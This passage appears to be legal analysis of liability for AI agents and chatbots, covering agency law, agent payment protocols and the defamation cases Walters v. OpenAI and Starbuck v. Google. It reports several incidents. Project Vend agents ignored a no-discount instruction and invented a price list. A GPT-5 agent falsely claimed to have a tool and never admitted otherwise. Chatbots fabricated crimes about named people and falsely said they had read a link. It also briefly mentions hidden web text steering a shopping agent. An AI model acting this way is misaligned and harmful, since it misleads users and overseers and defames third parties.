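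A customer dealing with a software agent also has one fewer party to sue. A human agent who claims authority he does not have is normally liable to the outsider. If the manager wrongly says she may sell the delivery van, and the buyer reasonably believes her, he can sue her even if he cannot sue the owner. Human agents are also liable for their own wrongs. If a human employee had sent a supplier the price list that Opus 5.5 invented, the supplier could have sued him for fraud, and usually his employer as well. When software sends the list, it is possible that nobody at the deployer knew the figures were false, which would make damages for fraud much harder to obtain. The supplier may still be able to cancel the contract, because American law allows that even for an innocent misrepresentation if it was material.

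The deployer loses the protection that an employer has when an employee acts for his own purposes. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Seymour Cash had exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". If one of those messages had gone to a supplier and defamed him, the company could not have argued that the agent was acting outside its job. A court might limit liability to foreseeable kinds of harm, but that rule would concern the deployer's conduct rather than the scope of the agent's job.

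### The case for legal agents made of software

Samir Chopra, a philosopher, and Laurence White, a lawyer, argued against the Restatement's position in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They proposed that courts treat an artificial agent as the legal agent of its operator, without necessarily making it a legal person. The law has never required an agent to have full capacity to contract for itself; a minor, for example, can bind an adult principal. The operator's instructions and permissions would define the software's actual authority, while apparent authority would protect outsiders. Chopra and White thought this was more accurate than the fiction that the operator intends every contract the software makes. They also thought it was fairer to operators, who would not be bound by deals that the other side should have recognised as unauthorised.

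They also invoked Roman law, under which slaves had no legal personality but could make contracts that bound their masters. The comparison is morally uncomfortable, and it is inexact because a slave was a human being with a will of his own, but the Roman rules on shops resemble those a modern court would apply. An owner who put a slave in charge of a shop was fully liable for dealings within that appointment, unless he excluded them by a notice in clear letters in front of the shop. A notice hidden elsewhere did not count, and a modern judge would probably treat a notice on an unopened web page the same way.

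One objection is that the law can get these results without calling software an agent. In the cube example, the 25% discount is enforceable under the objective theory, and the $1 Cybertruck deal fails under the law of mistake. Chopra and White add a clearer way to ask whether a deal was within the agent's authority, which helps when nobody on the deployer's side held a belief that a judge could call mistaken. Their proposal helps much less with loyalty and the agent's own liability. A duty means little if the party that owes it has no assets and cannot be sued, and once lawmakers let software own assets and be sued, they have gone most of the way to making it a legal person.

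Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, uses agency law differently in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). His argument does not depend on software being a legal agent. He starts from problems of delegation that are familiar in agency law and economics. Agents know things their principals do not, have discretion, may be disloyal and may delegate further. He argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work badly on systems whose decisions are hard to interpret and which act at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible and to allocate liability for them.

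Andon Labs' report describes an agent running on GPT-5 that claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts. An employee who knew it had no such tool warned it that he might replace its model or shut it down, much as a manager might threaten to fire a person. The agent offered to stop using the tool but never admitted that it didn't exist. The monitoring in Project Vend was not much better, since Seymour Cash had the same blind spots as the agent it supervised.

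Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, are more optimistic in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They oppose legal personhood for AI agents and hold humans responsible for what the agents do. They also argue that people can use the ways programs interact to discipline AI agents, perhaps more effectively than rules discipline human agents. Project Vend partly supports this. Andon Labs' agents ignored a written instruction not to give discounts, but a checkout that rejected any price below cost would have stopped the sale whatever the agent had agreed to. A deployer that could have added such a check but did not will struggle to argue that the discount was beyond its control.

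### Signed records of what a user allowed

Payment companies have begun to build checks of this kind for AI agents that buy things on a user's behalf. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced with more than 60 other organisations in September 2025, records the user's permission in digital documents called mandates. If the user is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of the cart, and the user approves them with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later alteration. If the user will be absent, she signs an instruction in advance that sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent buys within them. A further mandate shows the bank or card network that an AI agent took part. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the same month, lets an agent pay with a token that works only for one merchant, up to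 a set amount and for a limited time.

Such a record would settle some disputes quickly. A user who signed a cart containing a $100 cube can hardly deny ordering it, unless somebody else had her device. The record also shows the other side the agent's limits. The deployer's secret ban on discounts does not bind a customer, but a merchant that receives an instruction with a $120 ceiling cannot claim it believed the agent could spend $150.

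If a user asks for "good running shoes under $120" and the agent buys a $115 pair unsuitable for running, the signature proves what the user asked for and the price limit, but the parties can still disagree about what "good" means. The signature also doesn't show whether hidden text on the merchant's web page steered the agent to the expensive pair. A mandate signed by the seller's agent proves even less. If Claudius had signed a cart at $75, the signature would show that the price came from the shop's system, but not that anybody had authorised it. The signature would still help the customer, because giving an agent a signing key is strong evidence of apparent authority.

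American credit card law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit may not protect a buyer whose AI agent makes a purchase against her instructions. The law defines unauthorised use as use by a "person" other than the cardholder who has no actual, implied or apparent authority and whose use brings the cardholder no benefit. If the agent is not a person but the cardholder's instrument, its purchase looks like her own use of the card. She could still dispute the charge if the goods never arrived or were not what the merchant had agreed to supply. If the agent simply overspent, the signed ceiling would be her best evidence against a merchant that ignored it, but it would not help her if the agent stayed under the ceiling and bought the wrong thing.

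## Walters v. OpenAI: do warnings stop a false statement from being defamatory?

Air Canada's passenger and the car dealers' customers read the chatbots' words themselves and could decide whether to rely on them, but a person defamed by a chatbot usually takes no part in the conversation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), an American radio host sued over an accusation ChatGPT made to one journalist, who checked it and published nothing. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), it was the first defamation suit against an AI developer over a hallucination. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

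### The invented lawsuit

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows and calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". Fred Riehl, his friend for more than a decade, edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com and in 2023 sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Washington State's attorney general, Robert Ferguson, over his office's investigation of it. That day Riehl received a press release linking to the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

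OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) sets out the conversation from the company's logs. Riehl pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat and pasted in only the link. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents, which was true of the version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Riehl sent the link again, ChatGPT claimed to have reviewed the document and described a lawsuit against an unnamed treasurer of the foundation for embezzlement. When he sent it a third time, ChatGPT named the defendant as Walters, who had never been the treasurer. It then supplied the text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that does not exist. Alan Gottlieb heads the foundation.

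Riehl searched online for the accusation and found nothing, and the case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge stopped in September 2021. He then called Gottlieb, who said the story was "completely made up". All this took about an hour and a half. The next day Riehl and Walters each typed the same messages word for word, but ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation.

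Walters sued on 5 June 2023. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the case go ahead in January 2024 without giving reasons. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the same court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no fact that matters is genuinely in dispute. She held that the text was not defamatory, that OpenAI was not at fault, and that Walters could recover no damages, any one of which would have been enough. OpenAI's brief did not rely on Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for what others write.

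Walters filed one appeal, in November 2023, over legal fees from the case's brief time in federal court (Law360, *Man Allegedly Defamed By ChatGPT Appeals Attorney Fee Ruling*, 2023). *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reviews the case a year after the defamation ruling and mentions no appeal against it.

### Would a reader take it as fact?

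In Georgia a statement is defamatory only if a reader could have "reasonably understood" it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Courts often apply this test to satire and exaggeration. OpenAI cited a news network's suit against the television host Rachel Maddow, who had said that the network "really literally is paid Russian propaganda". The network lost because no reasonable viewer would have taken her literally.

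ChatGPT's summary was neither a joke nor an exaggeration. It was a sober account of a lawsuit, and OpenAI's argument was that nobody should have trusted it. Cason agreed that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have concluded that it stated actual facts. She relied on several pieces of evidence:

- ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link, and that its knowledge ended before the foundation sued.
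- A line below the text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." OpenAI's terms of use, which Riehl had accepted, contained a similar warning.
- Riehl had used ChatGPT for months and had already received what he called "flat-out fictional" answers.
- He admitted that he knew the output was false, from what he already knew of the lawsuit and from the checks he made.

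She also cited OpenAI's expert, Jules White. According to Yaron Dori, a lawyer who summarised the order, White thought that Riehl had contributed to the false answer by the way he prompted ChatGPT and by ignoring its warnings.

Cason exposed a weakness in this reasoning by writing that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". People verify a statement because they understand it as a claim of fact that may be true, and they don't do this with a statement they recognize as a joke. A reader can understand a sentence as an accusation and still doubt it, and the cases on satire concern only whether the reader understood it as an accusation.

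Another Georgia rule helps OpenAI more. A statement is not defamatory if none of its readers believed it, but the evidence on this was mixed. Riehl knew at once that Walters was not the treasurer and that the summary did not match the complaint. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes other parts of Riehl's testimony, in which he called the statements "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point." Riehl also testified that he did not know they were false until he spoke to Gottlieb. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that Riehl had at one point suspected that ChatGPT was describing some other lawsuit against Walters, but called that reading unreasonable. On a motion for summary judgment, a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, here Walters, so this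 ground was open to challenge.

Most of the evidence concerned Riehl in particular. Suppose instead that an employer asks a chatbot with web search about a job applicant she has never met, and it says that he once embezzled money. She has no document to check this against and no friend to call, and the chatbot has not told her that it lacks the information. Of OpenAI's evidence, only the warning below the text box would still apply. If that warning is enough, no one could sue over a chatbot's false accusation as long as the developer displays it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who thought Walters should never have sued, drew the same conclusion in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, writing that if the disclaimers are sufficient, "this litigation genre is moot".

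Cason's phrase "in Riehl's position" and the weight she gave to what he knew both favour a narrower reading of the ruling. Tedone, a London lawyer, also thinks that it did not establish a general "reasonable AI user" test. Other courts need not follow a Georgia trial court in any case.

### The gossip's defence

Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". The law does not excuse the gossip. Before the ruling, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh made a similar argument in *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. Someone who repeats a slander and labels it a rumour is as liable as the person who started it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential American summary of the law, this holds even if he says he does not believe it. Volokh concluded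 that a notice saying only that a statement may be wrong gives no more protection than these disclaimers do.

He also quoted a technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. If that is right, the same warning protects readers less as models improve.

The comparison with rumour is inexact because a gossip has heard the particular story and chooses to pass it on, whereas nobody at OpenAI had heard of the accusation against Walters. This difference matters a great deal for fault, but hardly at all for how a reader understands the words. On the reader's understanding, the weakness in OpenAI's position is that its warnings were general. It cited cases in which cautious wording defeated a claim, but in most of them the speaker hedged the disputed statement itself, with phrases such as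 "we believe" or "we do not know". ChatGPT stated the accusation against Walters flatly and supported it with an invented complaint. Walters also cited *Smith v. Stewart* (2008), in which the Georgia Court of Appeals held that calling a book fiction does not protect its author if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing real events.

### Measuring what warnings do

Whether readers heed such warnings is partly a factual question, which researchers have begun to test. In October 2023, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues asked 508 adults in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read the same conversation between a user and a chatbot, and a randomly chosen group also read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people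 found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Their existing attitudes mattered more. The sample was large enough to give a 92% chance of detecting a modest effect. But the chatbot's answers were correct, so the experiment did not test whether a notice helps people catch a falsehood.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested whether the position of a notice matters. In this small survey by a school student, 52 people rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI that had a notice at the top, a notice at the end in plain or bold type, or no notice. On a five-point scale, they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 when it was in bold and 3.12 when there was none, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scale can't have measured much, since people who saw no disclaimer still reported that it had influenced them. Some participants took the notice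 as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits and trusted it more.

Doubt expressed inside the answer works better. In an experiment reported by UC Irvine (2025), a model introduced its answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people's confidence in the answers fell significantly with each step down. Their confidence rose with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. From that figure and how often each model was confidently wrong, the researchers estimated that people would rely on a wrong answer nearly 10% of the time with GPT-4o and 40% of the time with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B.

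*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews research on chatbots that organisations offer to the public or their staff. It includes an experiment in which 77 people worked with a model that researchers had seeded with plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on it most copied whole paragraphs and accepted false information even after hesitating over it. The review found that warning labels may be a weak safeguard, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026).

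These results fit the distinction in Walters between a general disclaimer and a hedged statement. They do not settle the legal question, because a judge may hold that a reasonable reader heeds a warning that most real readers ignore. Greussing's and Todkar's participants also did not read an accusation against a named person, which might have made them more careful. But a court that treats a general disclaimer as decisive assumes an effect that the experiments have not found. In a case about a clinic's chatbot, the judges in Hamm declined to assume that consumers generally check what chatbots tell them.

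Developers also have a commercial reason to drop warnings. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who said that removing medical disclaimers makes people worry less about hallucinations and so use the product more.

### Negligence without an expert

Even if the text had been defamatory, Walters would still have had to prove at least negligence. Georgia courts judge negligence in defamation cases by what a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience normal in the defendant's profession would have done in its position. A plaintiff usually proves this through an expert witness.

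Walters called no witness to answer White's evidence for OpenAI. In his brief, Walters asserted that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI's brief had a section doing so, and added that negligence was normally a matter for the jury. White testified that every major publicly available language model could hallucinate and that OpenAI had "gone to great lengths" to reduce the problem, by training its models on enormous amounts of data and then refining them with human feedback. He also said that a developer could not feasibly check the accuracy of each reply as the model produced it. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) records that Cason also counted the company's warnings as evidence of care.

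Walters mainly argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make false statements. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would be liable for its language model's mistakes "no matter the care it took". She was right about that argument, because under it OpenAI could have avoided negligence only by not offering ChatGPT.

A better-prepared plaintiff could name specific precautions. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh borrowed the idea of a reasonable alternative design from product liability. A developer could check whether a quotation exists in its training data before displaying it, stop its model from using quotation marks for real sources, or have software recheck any answer that seems to accuse somebody of misconduct. He also noted that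 OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed many kinds of harmful output but never mentioned libel or reputation. Riehl's case allowed a simpler precaution. OpenAI knew that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not open links, so its software could have displayed a fixed notice saying so whenever a message consisted only of a link. The model had correctly told Riehl at first that it could not open his link, but it changed its answer when he repeated his request.

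A law clinic at New York University filed a brief supporting neither party (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*). According to NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, the clinic thought that asking only whether a developer could monitor replies in real time would leave people without a remedy, even if the developer knew its chatbot was repeating the same accusation. But the clinic also thought that if knowing chatbots sometimes hallucinate were enough to prove negligence, no company could deploy one. It suggested that courts look to other areas of law for a more nuanced test.

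Judge Cason did not have to choose a standard of care, because Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer does. Goldman sees a risk in measuring care by industry practice, because OpenAI largely sets that practice and will nearly always meet it, while smaller developers may not.

### Is a known error rate reckless?

A public figure must prove actual malice (knowledge that the statement is false, or recklessness about it) by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. Cason held that Walters was a public figure at least for the debate about gun rights, in which he had a large radio audience. Walters argued that the accusation concerned embezzlement, not gun rights, and that there was no controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented one. This was a serious objection because Georgia courts do not let a defendant create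 the controversy that makes the plaintiff a public figure. OpenAI defined the controversy more broadly, as the advocacy of gun-rights organisations, and argued that a charge of stealing from one of them would affect how much the public trusted Walters as an advocate.

Walters also had to show that the people responsible for the publication had that knowledge or recklessness, as *New York Times v. Sullivan* requires. OpenAI said that nobody at the company had written or reviewed the text, or known of it before Riehl read it. Walters objected that on this theory a company could release a machine that produces lies and escape liability, "no matter how severe the defamation", because no person was involved.

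Walters argued that OpenAI had the guilty knowledge before ChatGPT wrote about him. It knew that ChatGPT made things up, constantly told its users so, and kept it running anyway. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Walters found it hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was circulating false information. The warnings helped OpenAI on the question of how a reader would understand the output, but Walters used them as evidence of its state of mind. OpenAI argued that a company which warns its users is taking care.

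Cason sided with OpenAI. According to AEI, which approved of the result, she required evidence that someone at the company could have known that "the output Riehl received would probably be false". Knowing that mistakes were possible was not enough, because the awareness had to relate to "the specific challenged output itself".

This reasoning is persuasive when applied to an overall error rate. If a developer knows that two in every hundred statements its model makes about named people are false, it still expects any particular statement to be true. A newspaper that prints corrections every week is in much the same position, so treating such knowledge as recklessness would make every newspaper reckless.

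The argument is stronger for narrower groups of answers. If a developer's own tests showed that the model invents a summary nine times out of ten when a user insists that it read a link it cannot open, the people who saw those tests would know that the next such summary was probably false, even without knowing whom it would name. Leaving the fault unfixed would come much closer to recklessness. Cason's first formulation is compatible with this argument, though her reference to the specific output may not be. Walters had no such figures and relied on ChatGPT's general tendency to invent. A complaint to the company about a particular falsehood is a more direct way to prove knowledge, and it became the issue in *Starbuck v. Google*. Walters had not complained to OpenAI before he sued.

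Goldman read the ruling as implying that a developer that takes steps against hallucinations cannot have actual malice. Such a rule would go too far, because a company can work hard to reduce errors in general and still ignore one it knows about.

### A plaintiff who was not harmed

Walters confirmed under oath, at his pretrial deposition, that he was not claiming to have been harmed. Nobody had told him that they believed the accusation, and in text messages he had celebrated the lawsuit's "massive publicity". Goldman thought Walters should have dropped the case after the deposition.

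Walters argued that he did not need to prove harm, because the law presumes damage when a false statement accuses someone of a crime. Cason held that he had rebutted the presumption by admitting he was not harmed. She also held that he had to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages, because the statement concerned a matter of public interest. Walters had relied on *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), in which the US Supreme Court did not require actual malice for presumed damages over a false credit report sent to only five subscribers. A chatbot's reply to one user is more like that report than a newspaper article, and the comparison may help a private person more than it helped Walters, a well-known broadcaster.

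Georgia also bars punitive damages unless the plaintiff has first asked for a correction or retraction. Walters said asking would have been pointless, because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not retract a statement made in a private chat. But a request would also have alerted OpenAI to the error.

The result might have been different if Riehl had published the accusation. Benesch, a law firm, asks whether he could then have been liable for repeating it without checking, and AEI thinks a newspaper that did so would be easier to sue than the developer.

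English law would have helped OpenAI less on fault, because a claimant there does not have to prove it. But section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 requires the claimant to prove that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Tedone doubts that a statement to one person who did not believe it could meet that requirement. A single reader might be enough if she were a sponsor who believed the accusation and cancelled a contract because of it.

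## Starbuck v. Google: what a company knows after it has been told

Mark Walters did not complain to OpenAI before he sued, so he could not show that anyone there knew what ChatGPT had written about him. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist in Tennessee who campaigns against companies' diversity policies, complained to Google repeatedly over 20 months. He is suing the company over a long list of invented crimes, and in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his case. She decided only that he might be able to prove it, but that required her to consider what complaints can show about a company's state of mind.

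Starbuck had already sued Meta. According to Fortune, he discovered in August 2024, after a Harley-Davidson dealership that disliked his campaign posted a screenshot, that Meta's chatbot had placed him at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. They settled and he dropped the case, so no court ruled on what Meta had known.

### The complaints and the 22 statements

Starbuck's trouble with Google began in December 2023, when he learned that Bard, the company's first public chatbot built on a large language model, linked him to Richard Spencer, a white supremacist, and cited articles that did not exist. According to Starbuck's *Complaint*, Bard also supplied arguments for executing him, though it refused a similar request about a Democratic congresswoman. On 13 December he posted on X asking for a correction and tagged Google, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Jeff Dean, a chief scientist.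 Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who had tested Bard early and knew two of its engineers, contacted him the same day, and he emailed her the details.

He posted again on 22 February 2024, this time also tagging Jack Krawczyk, a senior director, who then followed his account. Two days later Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help and had just resigned. Starbuck's lawyers sent letters to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal support team confirmed receipt. The first of the 22 statements in the lawsuit appeared on 14 August. Starbuck sued on 22 October, and PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that he is claiming $15 million.

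Starbuck is not suing over anything Bard wrote, although a Google spokesman said that day that the issues mostly concerned Bard hallucinations the company had addressed in 2023. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the case as one about Bard. Google merged Bard into Gemini, now its main chatbot, in February 2024. It also offers Gemma, a model that outsiders can download and run themselves.

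| Product | Statements in the suit | Dates in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 15 | 14–21 August | Accusations of raping a minor; a conviction for violating a restraining order; involvement in the Capitol riot |
| Gemini | 6 | 26 August–9 October | An accusation of rape; a conviction for assault in 2001 |
| "Google AI", product not named | 1 | 17 October | Shooting a man in the leg |

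Starbuck attributes every statement from that week to Gemma except one of the first 15, on 20 August, for which he names no product. He says all 22 statements are false, and Google has not argued that any is true.

### Who read them

Starbuck has to prove that the statements were published to someone besides himself. Google told the court that he had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone the tools had misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

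Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received false statements about him. He also described two unnamed people. One was a woman who asked him whether "all those women" had really accused him, because a member of her mothers' group had found a biography generated by Google's AI. The other was a stranger who believed, from reading Google's AI, that Starbuck had joined the Capitol riot. By far the largest count of recipients came from Gemini's own output, according to which it had delivered false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

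Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe an AI whose statements he said were constantly false. Adams replied that she could not assume in Google's favour that the AI's statements were always false. She thought it possible that the AI had tracked and correctly counted its users, and had given the figure without manipulation by Starbuck. On that basis she inferred that some of those users had read the 22 statements, but warned that this might be difficult to prove.

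The figure is very weak evidence. A chatbot normally works from its training, its standing instructions and the current conversation. Google may keep logs of other users' conversations, but nothing in the complaint suggests that Gemini could search them. Starbuck appears to take the number from a conversation of 9 September, yet he also gives it as the total on the day he sued, six weeks later, when a real count would have risen. The number may be most useful for justifying a demand for Google's logs in discovery, when each side can obtain the other's documents and question its witnesses.

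Even a correct total would not show what each user had read. Courts presume that somebody read a newspaper article because all subscribers receive the same one, but a chatbot composes each reply separately. Gemma invented two accusers in one reply and a differently named one in another. Starbuck may therefore need to find a recipient for each statement. He already has a possible recipient for the abuse allegations of 15 August, which he says Gemma produced in response to a third party's questions.

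Google also relied on *Walters*, in which the judge found that a reasonable reader would not have taken ChatGPT's output as fact. Adams noted that the Georgia judge had ruled after discovery, with evidence about the reader and the warnings. Starbuck's complaint did not mention Google's warnings, and Adams would not consider their effect without knowing what they said or who had seen them. Delaware law, unlike the Georgia rule that helped OpenAI, does not require proof that a reader believed the accusation.

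### A chatbot's account of its own design

According to Starbuck, Gemini generated a reply on 9 September 2025 that described its own "dangerous tendency" to fabricate information about him. The reply attributed this to "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disagreed with, rather than simply a bug. A later reply stated that Google had wanted to silence a critic. Starbuck presents these replies as admissions. If accurate, they would prove actual malice, because Google would have set out to spread falsehoods about him.

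Adams also declined to assume, as Google argued, that manipulative prompts had produced the replies. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations, draws reasonable inferences in his favour, and asks whether he could possibly succeed. Adams would not rule out that the AI could examine its own design, learn that Google had built it to defame people like Starbuck, and report this accurately. "Sensational as that theory may be," she wrote, she would not disregard it before discovery. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, singles out the theory as the notable feature of the case.

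The rule required the judge to accept that Gemini had generated the words. It is less clear that she had to treat them as possibly true, because a judge only has to draw reasonable inferences. She relied on the point that the AI's exact capabilities are "not yet universally understood". That is correct, but engineers understand enough about how chatbots answer questions to make it doubtful that she could reasonably infer the words might be true.

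A model answers questions about itself as it answers any others, by picking likely next words. Training does not by itself record anyone's reasons in the model, so Gemini could have repeated an executive's motive only if somebody had written it into the training text or the standing instructions. Otherwise, the most likely source of the motive it gave was the large amount of online commentary accusing technology companies of political bias. After a user confronts a chatbot with a series of fabricated sex crimes, a confession of bias is a plausible continuation. Starbuck does not reproduce the prompts that led to the confession.

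Starbuck's complaint also gives good reasons to distrust a chatbot's admissions of error, which can themselves be false. Bard told him in 2023 that Google had acknowledged its error and apologised, but he says that Google did neither. When a user pressed Gemma, it withdrew its accusations of sexual abuse, but claimed in the same reply that the women it had invented had accused him of workplace mistreatment.

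Anyone can test whether Gemini invents things about Starbuck by asking it again, but checking its explanation of why Google built it that way requires other evidence, such as training records, standing instructions and the testimony of engineers. Google or Starbuck could also ask the same questions many times about people of differing politics and compare the inventions. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, reported that Gemma invented a story about a state trooper when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. This fits Starbuck's theory. But Google's search engine has also allegedly invented misconduct by a solar company and a fiddler, neither of whom had any evident political quarrel with Google, which suggests a general fault.

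### Whose knowledge counts

For the purposes of the motion, both sides agreed that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. As in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, he must show that the individuals responsible for the publication had it. At a newspaper those are the reporter and editors who handled the article, but nobody at Google handled Gemini's replies. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* lists as a likely defence the argument that hallucinations do not result from human choice and so cannot meet the actual malice requirement.

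If someone who could correct the chatbot learns of a complaint and decides to leave the chatbot unchanged, that decision can be the human choice. In the version Adams described, the lawyers' letters might have identified the accusations and reached the people who police the AI's output, and those people might have done nothing although they could have acted. If Starbuck can prove that, he will have evidence of actual malice.

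Nobody gave the court the letters, so Adams did not know which statements they identified, if any. She thought they might have covered the same 22, but both letters were sent before any of those statements appeared, so at most they were about earlier versions of the same accusations. That might be enough for the sexual assault claims. It is hard to see how it could be enough for the 17 October story that Starbuck shot a man over a parking space in Nashville, unless Google's AI had produced it before the letters were sent.

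Starbuck would answer that he had warned Google about a pattern. From a letter about one invented rape accusation, a company learns only that this accusation is false, but from proof that its chatbot makes up crimes whenever anyone asks about Robby Starbuck, it learns that the next accusation is probably false too. Such a pattern is much narrower than the general tendency to make mistakes on which Walters relied.

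The dates also affect the strength of the evidence. Fifteen of the statements appeared within nine days of the second letter, when Google's staff may still have been deciding what to do. The other seven appeared between two and nine weeks after it, and Google will find those harder to explain.

Google objected that the letters had gone to its legal department, not its engineers. Adams found no binding authority requiring Starbuck to write to the engineers. She was also not convinced that the legal department had no part in policing the AI, since managing such a product is "certainly a team effort". A rule that counted only the engineers' knowledge would reward a company for keeping complaints away from them. But if any employee's knowledge were enough, the *New York Times* would have lost *Sullivan* because of the stories in its own files. Discovery may settle the matter more simply by showing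 whose job it was to act on such letters and whether they read them.

The posts on X are weaker evidence. Tagging Pichai does not prove that he read them, but Krawczyk probably saw the one that tagged him, since he followed Starbuck afterwards. The posts concerned Bard's claims about Spencer, not the later accusations of sexual assault, but Adams kept them in the case because Bard and Gemini may share a design. Sonnenberg certainly knew of the complaint, but the complaint describes her as an early tester, not as someone responsible for what Bard wrote.

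Adams also accepted the invented articles as support for actual malice, because courts have treated a fabricated story as evidence of it. This reasoning does not transfer well to software, because a reporter who makes up a source knows that he has done so, but a language model can generate one without any person knowing.

### Damages and the questions left open

Google argued that Tennessee law governed the case and that Starbuck had not described any real injury. Tennessee, unlike Delaware, does not presume injury. Adams did not need to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury and Starbuck had described his fear that someone who believed the accusations would attack him or his family. At trial he would have to separate this fear from the fear caused by the credible threats he says he faces anyway over his activism.

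Google assumed for the motion that an AI system's output can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on whether it can. She also did not decide whether Google's warnings protect the company or whether Starbuck provoked the replies. Google's motion did not rely on Section 230. The ruling also reflects Delaware's low threshold, under which judges ask only whether the plaintiff's success is conceivable, rather than whether the claim is plausible, as federal judges do. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Eugene Volokh recorded six days after the ruling, covers these "unusually permissive" rules and the risk of a wave of costly lawsuits. The case now moves to discovery, and no later ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

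### Other plaintiffs, with and without notice

A federal case includes clearer allegations about notice. James Keene served time for a drug conspiracy, and the FBI used him as a prison informant against a suspected serial killer. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated in May and June 2025 that Keene was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. Keene says he complained three times, and that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin in Illinois allowed most of the claim to proceed.

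Keene amended his complaint a month later. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that on 15 June 2026 an overview again said he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. An overview had said almost exactly the same thing a year earlier, before his third complaint. Starbuck has not yet documented anything so precise. If Google did apologise, somebody there read the complaint and accepted that the statement was false. Keene, whom the court treats as a limited public figure, would still have to connect that person to those who run AI Overviews. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

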